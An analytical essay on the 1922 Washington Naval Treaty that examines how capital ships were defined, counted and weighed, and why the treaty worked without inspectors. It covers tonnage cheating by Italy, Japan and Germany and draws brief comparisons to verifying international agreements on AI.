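# Were battleships limited because they could be counted? Capital ships, conversion and the comparison with AI

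## The 1922 treaty and the ships it limited

In the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their largest warships. They signed it on 6 February 1922, and it lapsed at the end of 1936. Under the treaty, the three biggest navies gave up dozens of ships, several of them half built, although it did not provide for inspectors. A common explanation is that battleships were easy to limit because rivals could easily count them, since each country had few, they took years to build, and nobody could mistake one for a merchant ship. People now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence, asking whether governments could count AI chips or data centres as they once counted battleships. Both the explanation and the comparison depend on what the five powers agreed to count.

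### Capital ships and the race of 1921

A battleship of that time was a thickly armoured steamship with a handful of very large guns, roughly 12 to 16 inches in bore, in rotating turrets. A battlecruiser had guns of similar size and was often just as big, but had less armour so that it could go faster. Naval officers called both types capital ships. *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (Salmond, 1922), the New Zealand delegate's report, also gives the older term, "ship of the line", which survives in the French text of the treaty. Everything smaller (cruisers, destroyers, submarines) counted as auxiliary.

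Navies ranked themselves by capital ships because no smaller ship was likely to survive a gun battle with one. In Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon called them the strategic forces of their day because they could cross oceans and project a government's power far from home. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, told delegates in the conference's opening speech that his naval experts took capital-ship tonnage as a fair measure of navies' relative strength. The US Senate printed the speech in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). On this view, the tonnage of smaller types should be in reasonable proportion to that of capital ships.

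By then the United States was well into its 1916 programme of ten battleships and six battlecruisers. The Spectator (1921) reported that American yards had finished one of the battleships and that some of the others were 60 to 80 per cent complete. According to Salmond, the government had already spent 332 million dollars on the fifteen unfinished ships. Japan was pursuing an "8-8 fleet" of eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a post on the naval-history blog Naval Gazing. Costlow (2022) reports in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* that Japan's naval budget grew nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921.

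Britain had the most ships but very little money. According to Salmond, it was preparing to build four more, each weighing nearly 50,000 tons and costing about £10 million. Hughes's paper gave the total for the same four as 172,000 tons, or 43,000 each. The ships existed only as plans, and two official documents already gave sizes that differed by several thousand tons per ship.

Salmond thought the treaty's main purpose was financial, and historians agree. In *The Washington Naval Treaty*, written for the US Navy's history service, Somogyi and Blanton (2022) wrote that financial worry was the most important reason the powers came to negotiate, and that voters who blamed the arms race for the First World War also played a part. A capital ship also lost value quickly, because a rival could always build a better one. Hughes said that "one program inevitably leads to another" and proposed stopping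 all of them at once.

### Hughes's proposal

The conference opened on 12 November 1921, and Hughes presented a complete plan that day. Under it, the United States, Britain and Japan would abandon every capital ship they were building or planning, scrap many older ones, and build no more for at least ten years. He based the size of the resulting fleets on what each navy already had, and left France and Italy for later.

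The United States was to scrap fifteen new ships and fifteen old ones, 845,740 tons in all. Britain was to drop its four planned ships and scrap nineteen older ones, for 583,375 tons. Japan was to scrap seven new ships and ten old ones, 448,928 tons, and give up eight more that it had not begun. The Spectator gave the total as 66 ships. That figure leaves out the four planned British ships, whose keels had not been laid, but includes two Japanese battlecruisers for which the yards had only gathered material. The tonnages, which add up to 1,878,043, include all six of these ships. Finished battleships may have been easy to count, but the negotiators chose the stage at which an unfinished one counted.

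Hughes named only some of the ships to be scrapped, although people often say he named them all. In his paper he named every ship that the three navies would keep: 22 British, 18 American and 10 Japanese. Among the ships to be scrapped, he named Japan's newest, such as the *Mutsu*, *Tosa* and *Kaga*, and identified most of the rest by class or by a cut-off, such as every American battleship older than the *Delaware* and *North Dakota*. The finished treaty was more thorough, with tables that name 28 American, 20 British and 16 Japanese ships for immediate disposal and also include four British and eight Japanese projects that had no names.

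Hughes also wanted to limit smaller ships. The United States and Britain would each be allowed 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, and Japan 270,000, with separate totals for submarines and aircraft carriers. He proposed no limit on naval aircraft because, according to a note in the plan, builders could easily adapt them from commercial types, which made limits impracticable. The plan also exempted vessels that a navy could easily convert from merchant ships.

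Three months of bargaining followed. Japan's delegates wanted 70 per cent of American strength, which their navy had calculated it needed to win a war in the western Pacific. They settled for 60 per cent in return for a ban on new bases and fortifications across most of that region. They also fought to keep the *Mutsu*, which Hughes had listed as launched but unfinished. According to Naval Gazing, the Japanese replied that it had entered service a few weeks before and that schoolchildren had helped to pay for it. Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up the older *Settsu*. To balance this, the Americans could complete two nearly finished sisters of their battleship *Maryland*, and the British could build two new ships.

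Negotiators dropped the proposed ceilings on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Britain said it needed about 70 cruisers to police its empire, and France led the opposition to a British attempt to abolish submarines. The deal on capital ships stayed close to the plan. According to figures Krepon took from a 1968 study, the United States gave up 771,000 tons of the 846,000 Hughes had offered, Japan gave up 415,000 of the 449,000 he had asked for, and Britain gave up 591,000, slightly more than he had asked for.

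### How the treaty counts

The official British print, HM Stationery Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), contains two methods of counting capital ships. Chapter II, Part 1 lists the name and tonnage of each ship that a party could keep from its 1922 fleet, and Article II required the United States, Britain and Japan to dispose of all the others. France and Italy had nothing to scrap immediately. The treaty limited future fleets with a ceiling in tons.

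| Party | Capital ships on the list | Their listed tonnage | Ceiling for replacements, in tons | Ceiling for aircraft carriers, in tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |

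The lists contain 70 ships, but their tonnages are not strictly comparable. Part 4 of the same chapter let each completed ship keep the rating her navy had given her under its own system of measurement. The French and Italian figures are also in metric tons, which are about 1.6 per cent lighter than the 2,240-pound ton used elsewhere in the treaty. Salmond's sum of the five totals, 1,786,390 tons, therefore combines figures that differ in both unit and method of measurement.

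The treaty named the ships each navy could keep, and a ship on the list was legal whatever her tonnage. Britain kept the *Hood*, which at 41,200 tons was well over the treaty's limit for new ships. Four small, elderly Italian ships of 12,600 tons each were listed individually, as the *Hood* was. To check compliance with this part of the treaty, a rival needed to know only which ships a navy still had, not what they weighed.

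The treaty also restricted rebuilding, because a list of named ships would mean little if navies could rebuild them freely. A party could add up to 3,000 tons of deck armour or hull bulges to a listed ship to protect it against aircraft and submarines. With small exceptions, mostly for France and Italy, parties could not change a ship's side armour or the calibre, number or mounting of its main guns.

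For new ships, weight was everything. Article V set a maximum of 35,000 tons for any one capital ship and Article VI a maximum gun calibre of 16 inches. The national ceilings in Article IV follow from the first of these by multiplication: 525,000 tons is fifteen ships of the largest permitted size, 315,000 is nine and 175,000 is five. Year-by-year tables show the American, British and Japanese fleets arriving at fifteen, fifteen and nine ships by 1942. France and Italy reserved the right to divide their tonnage as they liked, into a few large ships or more small ones. (Somogyi and Blanton and Costlow all give the ceilings as 500,000 tons for the two largest navies and 300,000 for Japan. Those were the figures in Hughes's proposal.)

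The ceilings were eventual limits, and the treaty did not require anybody to meet them in 1922. Once Britain had finished its two new ships and scrapped four old ones in exchange, it would still have 558,950 tons. The excess would disappear as ships wore out. A party could replace a capital ship twenty years after her completion and lay the keel of the successor three years before that, subject to a ten-year building holiday. Apart from the two British ships and some French and Italian tonnage from 1927, no power could lay down a capital ship until November 1931.

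The drafters could not list these future ships, so they had to define them. A capital ship "hereafter built" was any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches. Naval Gazing traces these limits to the *Hawkins* class, a group of large British cruisers. A navy could build as many ships within the limits as it could pay for. Any ship that exceeded them was either a capital ship or a carrier and counted against the national allowance.

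The treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a warship of over 10,000 tons designed "for the specific and exclusive purpose of carrying aircraft". It capped each navy's total carrier tonnage, normally limited each carrier to 27,000 tons, and banned carriers from having guns above 8 inches. The gun limit stopped a navy from building a battleship with a flight deck and classing it as a carrier.

Both definitions depended on a measure that the conference had to invent. A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight and so changes with whatever is on board. The conference defined standard displacement as the weight of a ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea", with ammunition, stores and drinking water, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. According to Naval Gazing, the Americans pressed for leaving out the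 fuel because their ships had to cross the Pacific, and counting it would have used up part of their tonnage limit on range that an Italian ship in the Mediterranean did not need. The compromise was fair, but standard displacement was hard to observe because no ship went to sea in that condition. An outsider had to calculate the figure or take the owner's word for it.

### Notices without inspectors

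The treaty relied on each party to report its own ships. Chapter II, Part 3 obliged a party replacing a capital ship or a carrier to tell the others promptly. It had to name the ships due for replacement and give the dates on which its government authorised the new ones and on which it laid each keel. It also had to report each new ship's standard displacement and principal dimensions (length and beam at the waterline, and mean draught) when it laid the keel, and again on completion. Article XVI extended much the same duty to warships that a party's yards built for countries outside the treaty.

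Hughes had asked for somewhat more. His draft would have forbidden the parties to make parts of hulls, engines or guns before they had authorised a ship, and would have required that all the powers receive a list of such parts. It also called for a notice whenever a party scrapped a ship that it had replaced. None of this reached the final text, but that text did add the dimensions, which a foreign naval architect could use to check the tonnage. At first the duty applied only to the two British ships, because France and Italy laid down no capital ships in the 1920s, although they could have done so from 1927.

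The treaty did not provide for any inspection of dockyards, ships in service or the wrecks of scrapped ships, and it created no body to receive complaints. A party that felt threatened by a change of circumstances could ask for a conference, and any party could leave on two years' notice, though not before the end of 1936. The lack of inspection suited the American government. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Between the world wars 1919 1939* records that Woodrow Wilson had refused foreign inspection on American soil after the First World War, and that Frank Kellogg, a later secretary of state, said in 1926 that arms limitation "must depend upon the good faith of nations". The American government did not accept a right of inspection, even in principle, until June 1932, in a different negotiation.

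### From 1922 to 1936

The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923. Competition moved to cruisers just under the 10,000-ton limit, and a conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit them because the British and the Americans could not agree on what parity between two differently built fleets would mean. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set ceilings for cruisers, destroyers and submarines among the three largest navies. It also extended the holiday in capital-ship building to 1936 and had those navies scrap nine more capital ships, reducing their combined total from 48 to 39. Japan then asked for full parity, and Britain and the United States refused. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the 1922 treaty required, and it later walked out of the London conference that opened in 1935. The United States, Britain and France signed a second London treaty in 1936 without Japan or Italy.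 The Washington limits expired on 31 December of that year.

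## Why battleships are said to have been easy to limit

The capital-ship limits lasted until the end of 1936 without inspectors, and the usual explanation is the nature of the ships themselves. In 19FortyFive's *Asia's Arms Race*, the political scientist Robert Farley says that the treaty benefited greatly because battleships are "easy to define and hard to hide". This is a strong argument. A battleship was one of the largest machines of its time. Few yards in the world could build one, and they did the work in the open, over about three years. No shipping company wanted a vessel with thick armour and 16-inch guns, so a government caught building one had no innocent explanation. Rivals would find out long before the ship could fight, so inspectors could have told them very little that they did not already know.

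Farley does not claim this was the only cause. He adds that most of the powers were short of money after the First World War, and that the treaty in effect conceded Japan's superiority in its home waters. Other political scientists have built the same idea into general theories of arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use capital ships as an example of a weapon that states could limit by relying on spies and newspapers.

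### Five premises

The argument has five premises: battleships were few, large, slow to build, visible and without civilian counterparts. Each of these properties helps a treaty in a different way.

Because capital ships were few, the drafters could name all 70 that the five powers kept, and anyone holding the list could recognise an extra one. But the small numbers also made cheating more worthwhile. Japan kept ten capital ships, so a single secret ship would have enlarged its battle line by a tenth. Coe and Vaynman use nuclear weapons to illustrate the general point, arguing that a limit of a hundred needs less monitoring than a limit of zero because cheating changes the balance of power more when the limit is zero.

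Because of its size, a battleship needs a very long slipway, deep water and heavy cranes, so a rival knows which yards to watch for cheating. Building one is also slow, which gives the rival time to discover the ship and respond.

Visibility means that a rival can see an object without asking permission. Large objects are often visible, but one kept in a closed shed is hidden. The argument therefore depends on battleships having been both large and out in the open.

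Because battleships have no civilian counterpart, a government that builds more than its limit cannot claim that the extra ships are for civilian use. Nor can it keep a reserve of battleships in merchant service and arm them when war approaches. The limit also doesn't require shipping lines to give anything up.

### Four things an outsider might need to know

The number of ships is only one of several things an outsider may need to establish when checking a treaty, though people often sum up these premises by saying that battleships could be counted.

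Countability is how reliably an outsider can establish how many units a state has. Nobody at Washington doubted that Japan had the *Mutsu*, but the delegates argued about whether she was finished. That was a question of discreteness, meaning whether there is a clear gap between what counts and what does not. For new ships, the gap in size was wide. The treaty set the line at 10,000 tons, and Britain's four planned ships would each have been more than four times as heavy. But there was no clear gap between an unfinished ship and a finished one, because ships are built gradually.

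Measurability is how reliably an outsider can establish a unit's size or power once its existence is known. Farley writes that Japan built ships slightly larger than the treaty allowed and relied on secrecy to get away with it. Farley's remark that battleships are hard to hide therefore applies to the ships but not to their tonnage. None of the five premises makes a ship much easier to measure, since a ship can be huge, conspicuous and unmistakably military and still weigh a thousand tons more than its owner admits.

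Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use "distinguishability" in *Dual Use Deception* to mean how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. The American battleship *Maryland*, with her turrets and 16-inch guns, could not pass for a liner. In both world wars, however, navies used Q-ships, which looked like harmless merchant ships but carried hidden guns, to lure submarines to the surface. An observer could count every steamer in a port correctly and still not know how many were Q-ships.

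### When a deal can do without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman ask why two rivals would run an expensive arms race when both would be better off negotiating the outcome it would produce and keeping the money. The standard answer is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a government can remove this fear whenever it likes by letting the other side inspect, so they have to explain why governments rarely do so.

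Their explanation is that inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who visits a naval base to look for forbidden guns also learns how well the other side defends it. A deal has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side could use the information to win a war. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. In Iraq in the 1990s, for instance, inspectors wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. The searches would also have shown how his guards protected him, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown.

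The argument takes the form of a game between state A, which monitors, and state B, which might arm. The game runs in short rounds. In each round, A can either act against B (by war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own), which ends the game, or offer B a share of what they are disputing. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it also decides whether to invest secretly in arms.

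The investment costs B an amount *k* and succeeds in that round with probability λ, so λ is high for weapons that a state can acquire quickly. Once B has the new weapons, everyone knows it has them. Until then, A discovers the attempt with probability τ. Without B's help, τ depends on unilateral monitoring by spies, intercepted messages and photographs. Cooperative monitoring, such as inspection, raises τ.

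In the absence of a deal, B arms, and A either tolerates this or responds at some cost. A deal saves these costs, and A can use the saving, *S*, to reward B for staying unarmed. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal without cooperative monitoring can hold if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here *G* is how much better off B would be with its new weapons than if A caught and punished it. The discount factor δ is a number below 1 that makes a payoff in the next round worth less than the same payoff now. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat: the expected gain from investing, minus the cost. The left-hand side is the largest reward that A could afford to offer, multiplied by the chance that B loses it, either because A catches the attempt or because the new weapons appear. Solving for τ gives the lowest chance of detection that will support a deal:

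τ ≥ [(δλ*G* − *k*)/(δ*S*) − λ]/(1 − λ)

Coe and Vaynman conclude in their Corollary 1 that two states will make a deal without cooperative monitoring if and only if their unilateral monitoring is strong enough to offset the temptation to cheat. The proof, in an online appendix, relies on better detection increasing the left-hand side of the first inequality without changing the right-hand side, so there is a single detection threshold. They also assume that rounds are too short for B to achieve much in each one, which keeps the threshold below certainty.

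If unilateral monitoring falls short of the threshold, B can raise τ by opening itself to inspection. But openness also has a ceiling, beyond which A would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. If the threshold is higher than the ceiling, no amount of inspection can sustain a deal and the two sides go on arming. If inspection revealed only whether B was complying, there would be no ceiling and they could always find a deal.

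The five premises fit this condition well. Large size, open construction and the lack of a civilian counterpart raise τ, and slow building lowers λ. Small numbers raise *G*, which works against a deal. Coe and Vaynman predict that warships will be easier to limit without cooperation than cyber weapons of similar impact, because only warships are large and easy for an outsider to tell from civilian objects. But the condition compares detection with the temptation to cheat, so it does not require any one of these properties. A fairly inconspicuous weapon could meet it if cheating gained little. Being conspicuous might not be enough if a single extra unit would decide a war.

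### What the navies believed

To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman look at what governments thought they could find out. Their fullest British source is a 1932 memorandum by the Admiralty, the department in charge of the Royal Navy. The Admiralty called it "clearly unnecessary" to investigate the number of ships and the size of their guns, because there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". It was less sure about weight. Spies could not detect a small excess of tonnage, but the Admiralty thought this unimportant because "large excess would be readily detected".

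This memorandum calls for some care, because the officials who wrote it also had a different reason to oppose inspection. Britain's stocks of war material had in some respects fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. A year later the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister responsible for the navy, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The officials therefore had a motive for calling inspection unnecessary. The memorandum also dates from ten years after the Washington conference, so it is better evidence of what the Admiralty had learned from living with the treaty than of what the negotiators believed when they signed it.

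Earlier statements support the same view, however. At the conference, a French speaker said that it was rather difficult to lay a keel and prepare the dockyards without the world knowing. For the American view, Coe and Vaynman rely on the historian Robert Kaufman, who wrote in 1990 that the United States "regarded the capital ship as easy to count and difficult to hide". The US Office of Naval Intelligence also gathered its own material and published reports for the American negotiators, as Munson describes in *ONI and the Washington Naval Conference of 1921-1922*.

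Another piece of their evidence is weaker than it seems. In 1921 Alexander Flint wrote for the Admiralty that it would soon hear from one source or another if somebody were building a battleship or a submarine. His letter was published in the same set of papers as War Office advice on supervising Germany's disarmament, so he was probably thinking of the defeated German navy. If he was right about both kinds of ship, the difficulty of building in secret cannot explain why the Washington conference limited battleships but not submarines.

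Kaufman also shows that the Americans did not want inspection. They expected to lose more than they gained from visits, partly because the Japanese might learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. This fits the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, but it makes the absence of inspectors harder to interpret. The powers may have left inspection out because they could manage without it, or because they disliked it and accepted whatever certainty they could get without it. In the theory, a deal survives in the second case only if unilateral monitoring also reaches the threshold. The documents show that officials were confident about numbers, but not that anyone compared that confidence with the temptation to cheat.

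The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's historical study *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) raises a further doubt. It found no sign that anyone in the negotiations leading to the interwar naval treaties had considered a formal control agency. If so, the delegates did not reject one as unnecessary. The study also found little connection between how closely an interwar treaty was supervised and how well the parties complied. It attributes compliance more to whether the parties had negotiated the terms or had them imposed, whether the terms respected their security, and their sense of national honour.

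That finding is weaker than it looks, because the most heavily supervised country was Germany, which had strong reasons to evade terms the victors had dictated. The naval powers had chosen their own limits, so comparing them with Germany does not show what inspectors would have added to a treaty that its parties wanted. The comparison does suggest that the temptation to cheat can be low for reasons unrelated to how easily rivals can see a ship.

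Coe and Vaynman also overstate their case slightly when they write that the Washington and London treaties had no provision for cooperative monitoring. Their own definition of cooperation includes voluntarily reporting information, and the Washington treaty's notices about new ships added a small amount of such reporting to unilateral monitoring. The notices could not expose a secret ship, because a government hiding one would not have reported it. But they gave rivals a declared tonnage to compare with what their attachés saw, and they made it a violation to lay a keel without notice.

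### Telling warships from merchant ships

Coe and Vaynman's condition combines everything that makes a weapon easy or hard to detect into a single number, τ. Vaynman and Volpe look more closely at one of these factors, the overlap between military and civilian technology, and divide it into two dimensions.

The first is distinguishability. Vaynman and Volpe assess it by asking how different the military and civilian versions look, how much their development, production and deployment differ, and how quickly somebody could convert the civilian version. The second is integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. They assess it by the technology's range of uses and its cost per unit. Distinguishability affects how much monitoring a treaty needs. Integration affects how much damage an inspection could do, because an inspector looking at a widely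 used technology is likely to learn about many things that the treaty does not cover.

Vaynman and Volpe score 24 military technologies as high or low on each dimension. Intercontinental missiles after 1970 were easy to tell from space rockets and had few other uses, so they were good candidates for limits. Peaceful and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology is fairly isolated from everything else, and states have let inspectors into their reactors. Drones and cyber weapons are hard to distinguish from civilian technology and are widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", because states need intrusive inspection but find it too risky to allow.

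Vaynman and Volpe rate warships high on both distinguishability and integration. They treat all metal ships from 1869, the date they give for the British turret ship HMS *Devastation*, to 2020 as a single case. They give three reasons for the high distinguishability score. Warships carry guns or missiles, armour and advanced engines that merchant ships lack. Yards build them to order with special equipment, whereas commercial yards mass-produce simpler steel hulls. The two kinds of ship also behave differently at sea, and in many countries they fly different flags and appear in different registers. Integration scores high because ships have so many uses, from fishing and carrying cargo to blockades and amphibious landings.

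For this combination, Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to rely on their own intelligence or to restrict inspections tightly, and the Washington treaty fits that expectation. Governments could do without inspectors because a battleship was easy to tell apart from other ships, and they had reason to keep inspectors out because a visitor to a shipyard would see much more than battleships. This refines the fifth premise: battleships had no civilian counterpart, but ships in general did, and a country's yards, steelworks and engineers could work on both warships and civilian ships.

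The coding is weakest on conversion. Vaynman and Volpe's codebook lists it as one of four attributes, but their three reasons for the ships' score do not include it. They mention some awkward cases in a footnote, among them the Q-ships and the merchant aircraft carriers of the Second World War, which were tankers and grain ships that flew civilian flags and operated aircraft against submarines. They also list a 1907 convention on converting merchant ships into warships, which suggests that governments did convert them. A single score for a century and a half of metal ships gives little information about which kinds were easy to convert, and it may be right for a battleship but wrong for a small carrier.

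The point about production is also less secure for 1922 than for today. Vaynman and Volpe take it from a 2005 RAND study comparing modern naval and commercial shipbuilding, and they describe commercial yards as relying on welding, whereas yards in the early 1920s still riveted most merchant ships. For more detail on how governments checked the naval treaties, they refer the reader to Coe and Vaynman. Vaynman and Volpe's classification of ships is useful, and it would put semiconductors, which they score as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, in the dead zone. But their work is not a second, independent source of evidence about the 1920s.

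### How much warning three years gives

One of the five premises is that battleships were slow to build, and its value depends on two other quantities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival has a 5 per cent chance of discovering a secret warship each month, regardless of what happened in earlier months. The probability that the rival misses the ship for *n* months in a row is then 0.95 to the power *n*.

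Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance each month of discovering a ship under construction. If the ship takes 36 months to build, the time the treaty allowed between laying down a replacement and retiring the old ship, the probability that the rival discovers it before completion is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84 per cent. If the government instead converts an existing ship in 6 months, the probability is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent. So far, this is the familiar argument that battleships were easy to limit because they took a long time to build.

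But discovering the build in the thirty-fifth month is not much use. If the rival needs 24 months to respond, it has to discover the 36-month build within the first 12 months, and it has only a 46 per cent chance of doing so. It cannot discover the 6-month conversion in time, however good its spies are. The table adds a rival with much better intelligence, again with invented figures.

| Chance of discovery each month | Time to complete the ship | Discovered before completion | Discovered at least 24 months before completion |
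|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 months | 84% | 46% |
| 5% | 6 months | 26% | 0% |
| 20% | 36 months | over 99% | 93% |
| 20% | 6 months | 74% | 0% |

Building time therefore matters only relative to how quickly a rival detects the ship and responds. Fast conversion can even shorten a cheat's lead if both sides are capable of it. Suppose the chance of discovery is still 5 per cent, and the rival starts an equivalent ship on the day it discovers the secret one, or at the latest when she enters service. If both sides need 36 months, the cheat stays ahead for about 17 months on average, which is the average delay before discovery. If both can convert a ship in 6 months, the lead is only about 5 months. The danger arises when only one side can convert quickly. A government that can convert in 6 months, against a rival that must build for 36, is ahead for about 35 months.

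Coe and Vaynman would object that a slow response need not prevent a deal. If monitoring is perfect, they argue, the rival learns of cheating at once and responds just as slowly as it would have without a deal. It has lost nothing by signing, and both sides have saved money in the meantime. This is right if the monitoring side gives up nothing it would need for its response. But under the Washington treaty, the United States scrapped ships that were well advanced and then stopped building capital ships for years. An American government that discovered a Japanese violation would have had to start building new ships from scratch, when without the treaty it would already have had them.

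Current proposals for agreements on AI raise the same question of timing. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a ban on undeclared training runs above a certain size, and points out that a monitor who discovers a run only after somebody has trained and copied the model has had no warning. He wants monitoring throughout training and a quick procedure for challenging anything suspicious.

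The naval powers eventually tried a simpler way to gain time, which was to require earlier notice of new ships. The Washington treaty had required a government to give notice only when it laid the keel. The London treaty of 1936 required it to send the others the ship's tonnage, armament and speed at least four months before that, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study. By then Japan had left the negotiations, so Britain and the United States received no such notices about the navy that worried them most.

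## What rivals could count and what they could not measure

If Japan had sent notices of its new battleships in 1937, Britain and the United States would have learned little about how many it was building, because their attachés in Tokyo were about to work that out themselves. But they would have learned the ships' tonnage, which American intelligence did not get right until well into the Second World War. Under the naval treaties, tonnage determined whether a new ship was legal, how much of its country's allowance it used, and whether it counted as a capital ship.

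### Weighing a ship from the shore

Nobody can put a battleship on a scale. Naval architects work out her displacement from the part of the hull that lies under water. In metric units:

displacement = 1.025 × length × beam × draught × *C*

Here 1.025 is the weight in tonnes of a cubic metre of seawater. The block coefficient, *C*, is the share of a rectangular box of the ship's length, beam and draught that the hull fills. An attaché with a clear view of a ship could estimate her length and beam, but *C* depends on her shape below the waterline. A 5 per cent error in *C* would put the weight off by the same percentage, or 1,750 tons on a 35,000-ton battleship.

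A ship's weight also grows much faster than its apparent size. A 41,000-ton battleship is 17 per cent heavier than a 35,000-ton one of the same shape, but only about 5 per cent longer, wider and deeper. Somebody expecting the smaller ship would see nothing odd about the larger one.

Draught was the worst problem, because standard displacement leaves out fuel and reserve boiler water, and a ship at sea always carries some. Military Wiki gives the Italian heavy cruiser *Gorizia* a standard displacement of 11,870 tonnes and a full load of 14,530. Her standard displacement was 1,710 tonnes over the treaty limit of 10,160 tonnes for a cruiser. If her hull at the waterline filled about 70 per cent of the rectangle around it, a reasonable guess for a cruiser, that excess made her sit about 63 centimetres lower in the water, while going from standard to full load lowered her by about 98 centimetres.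 A rival who saw her riding low could not tell whether she was over the limit or had just filled her tanks.

The dimensions that governments had to declare were of limited help. Article 12 of the second London treaty, which appears in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, added designed horsepower and speed to the measurements that the 1922 treaty already required. A foreign architect could check whether these numbers were consistent but not whether they were true, and a government that understated a ship's weight could understate her draught to match.

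The definition also allowed honest disagreement. It included stores and equipment "intended to be carried in war", and only the owner knew what it intended to carry. The best-known dispute over interpretation concerns the American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which the US Navy converted from unfinished battlecruisers. The 1922 treaty allowed such conversions up to 33,000 tons, and the navy listed both ships at that figure, although each weighed about 36,000 tons.

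The navy justified the difference with the treaty's 3,000-ton allowance for added protection. The drafters evidently meant the allowance for older ships being refitted, but the Americans applied it to two ships that had never been to sea. Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, treats this as bending the treaty, and says Britain also protested at how extensively the Americans had modernised their battleships. Exact measurement would not have settled the matter, because the two sides could have agreed on 36,000 tons and still disagreed about whether it was legal.

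### Ships over the limit

Other excesses were plain cheating. Hoffman writes that Japan understated the displacement of its new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons, which left room for more weapons, armour, fuel or ammunition. Italy did the same with its heavy cruisers and then with its battleships. It laid down the *Littorio* in 1934, when it was still bound by the Washington limit of 35,000 tons, and the finished ship displaced over 40,000.

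Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty. According to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), Britain agreed in 1935 that Germany could build up to 35 per cent of British strength if it followed the existing treaties' rules. A second agreement in 1937 repeated the limits on the size of ships. Germany declared the *Bismarck*, begun in 1936, at 35,000 tons, but the finished ship displaced about 41,000.

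| Ship | Declared tonnage | Actual standard displacement | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington* and *Saratoga* | 33,000 | about 36,000 | 9% |
| *Gorizia* | 10,000 | 11,683 | 17% |
| A Japanese cruiser declared at 10,000 tons, at the top of Hoffman's range | 10,000 | 13,000 | 30% |
| *Littorio* | 35,000 | over 40,000 | about 16% |
| *Bismarck* | 35,000 | about 41,000 | 17% |

The British found out about the *Gorizia* by accident. In August 1936 she was off Spain when aviation fuel exploded and blew out part of her bow, and she put into Gibraltar for repairs. The naval-history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island recounts that dockyard workers and Royal Navy staff could easily tell that she was far heavier and better armoured than Italy had said. Dockyard workers see the whole hull and have to know roughly what a ship weighs to support her, so the explosion gave the British the kind of access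 an inspector would have had. They reported what they found, but the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, never raised it with Rome.

Eden's silence fits the Admiralty's 1932 view that small excesses hardly mattered. The blog Naval Gazing takes much the same position, arguing that it was better to face a "10,000-ton" cruiser that really weighed 12,000 tons than the 20,000-ton ship with 10-inch guns that an enemy might have built without a treaty. Hoffman finds no sign that the extra weight of Japan's cruisers affected the outcome of any battle. He attributes the early Japanese victories around Guadalcanal to better tactics, training and weapons.

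This is persuasive about any one ship, but small excesses add up. The London treaty of 1930 allowed Japan twelve heavy cruisers. If each had been 3,000 tons overweight, together they would have hidden 36,000 tons, enough for three and a half more cruisers. That is an upper bound, because 3,000 tons was the worst case. The extra weight also would not have let the fleet cover more places at once, as extra ships would have. Hoffman's evidence also comes from a war that aircraft and submarines largely decided, which nobody at the Admiralty could have relied on in 1932.

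The Admiralty's other claim, that a large excess would be visible, depends on what counts as large. The *Bismarck* carried about 6,000 tons more than Germany admitted, roughly the weight of a light cruiser, but this made each dimension of the hull only about 5 per cent bigger. The excess would have had to be much larger for a rival to be confident of seeing it. Japan was about to build ships with an excess that large.

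### The *Yamato*

The Japanese battleship *Yamato*, the largest ever built, did not violate the naval treaties, though writers often cite her as the great violation. Hoffman points out that Japan began designing her in 1934, the year it gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and laid her keel only after the limits had expired. He also calls her a 72,000-ton ship, "twice the size" that the Washington treaty allowed, but that figure includes fuel and the treaty limit did not. Her standard displacement was 62,315 tons, or 1.8 times the limit. A history hosted by the U.S. Department of Defense gives 68,000 tons, and over 72,000 fully loaded. Even for a finished and famous ship, published figures differ by about 10,000 tons, depending on what load each writer includes.

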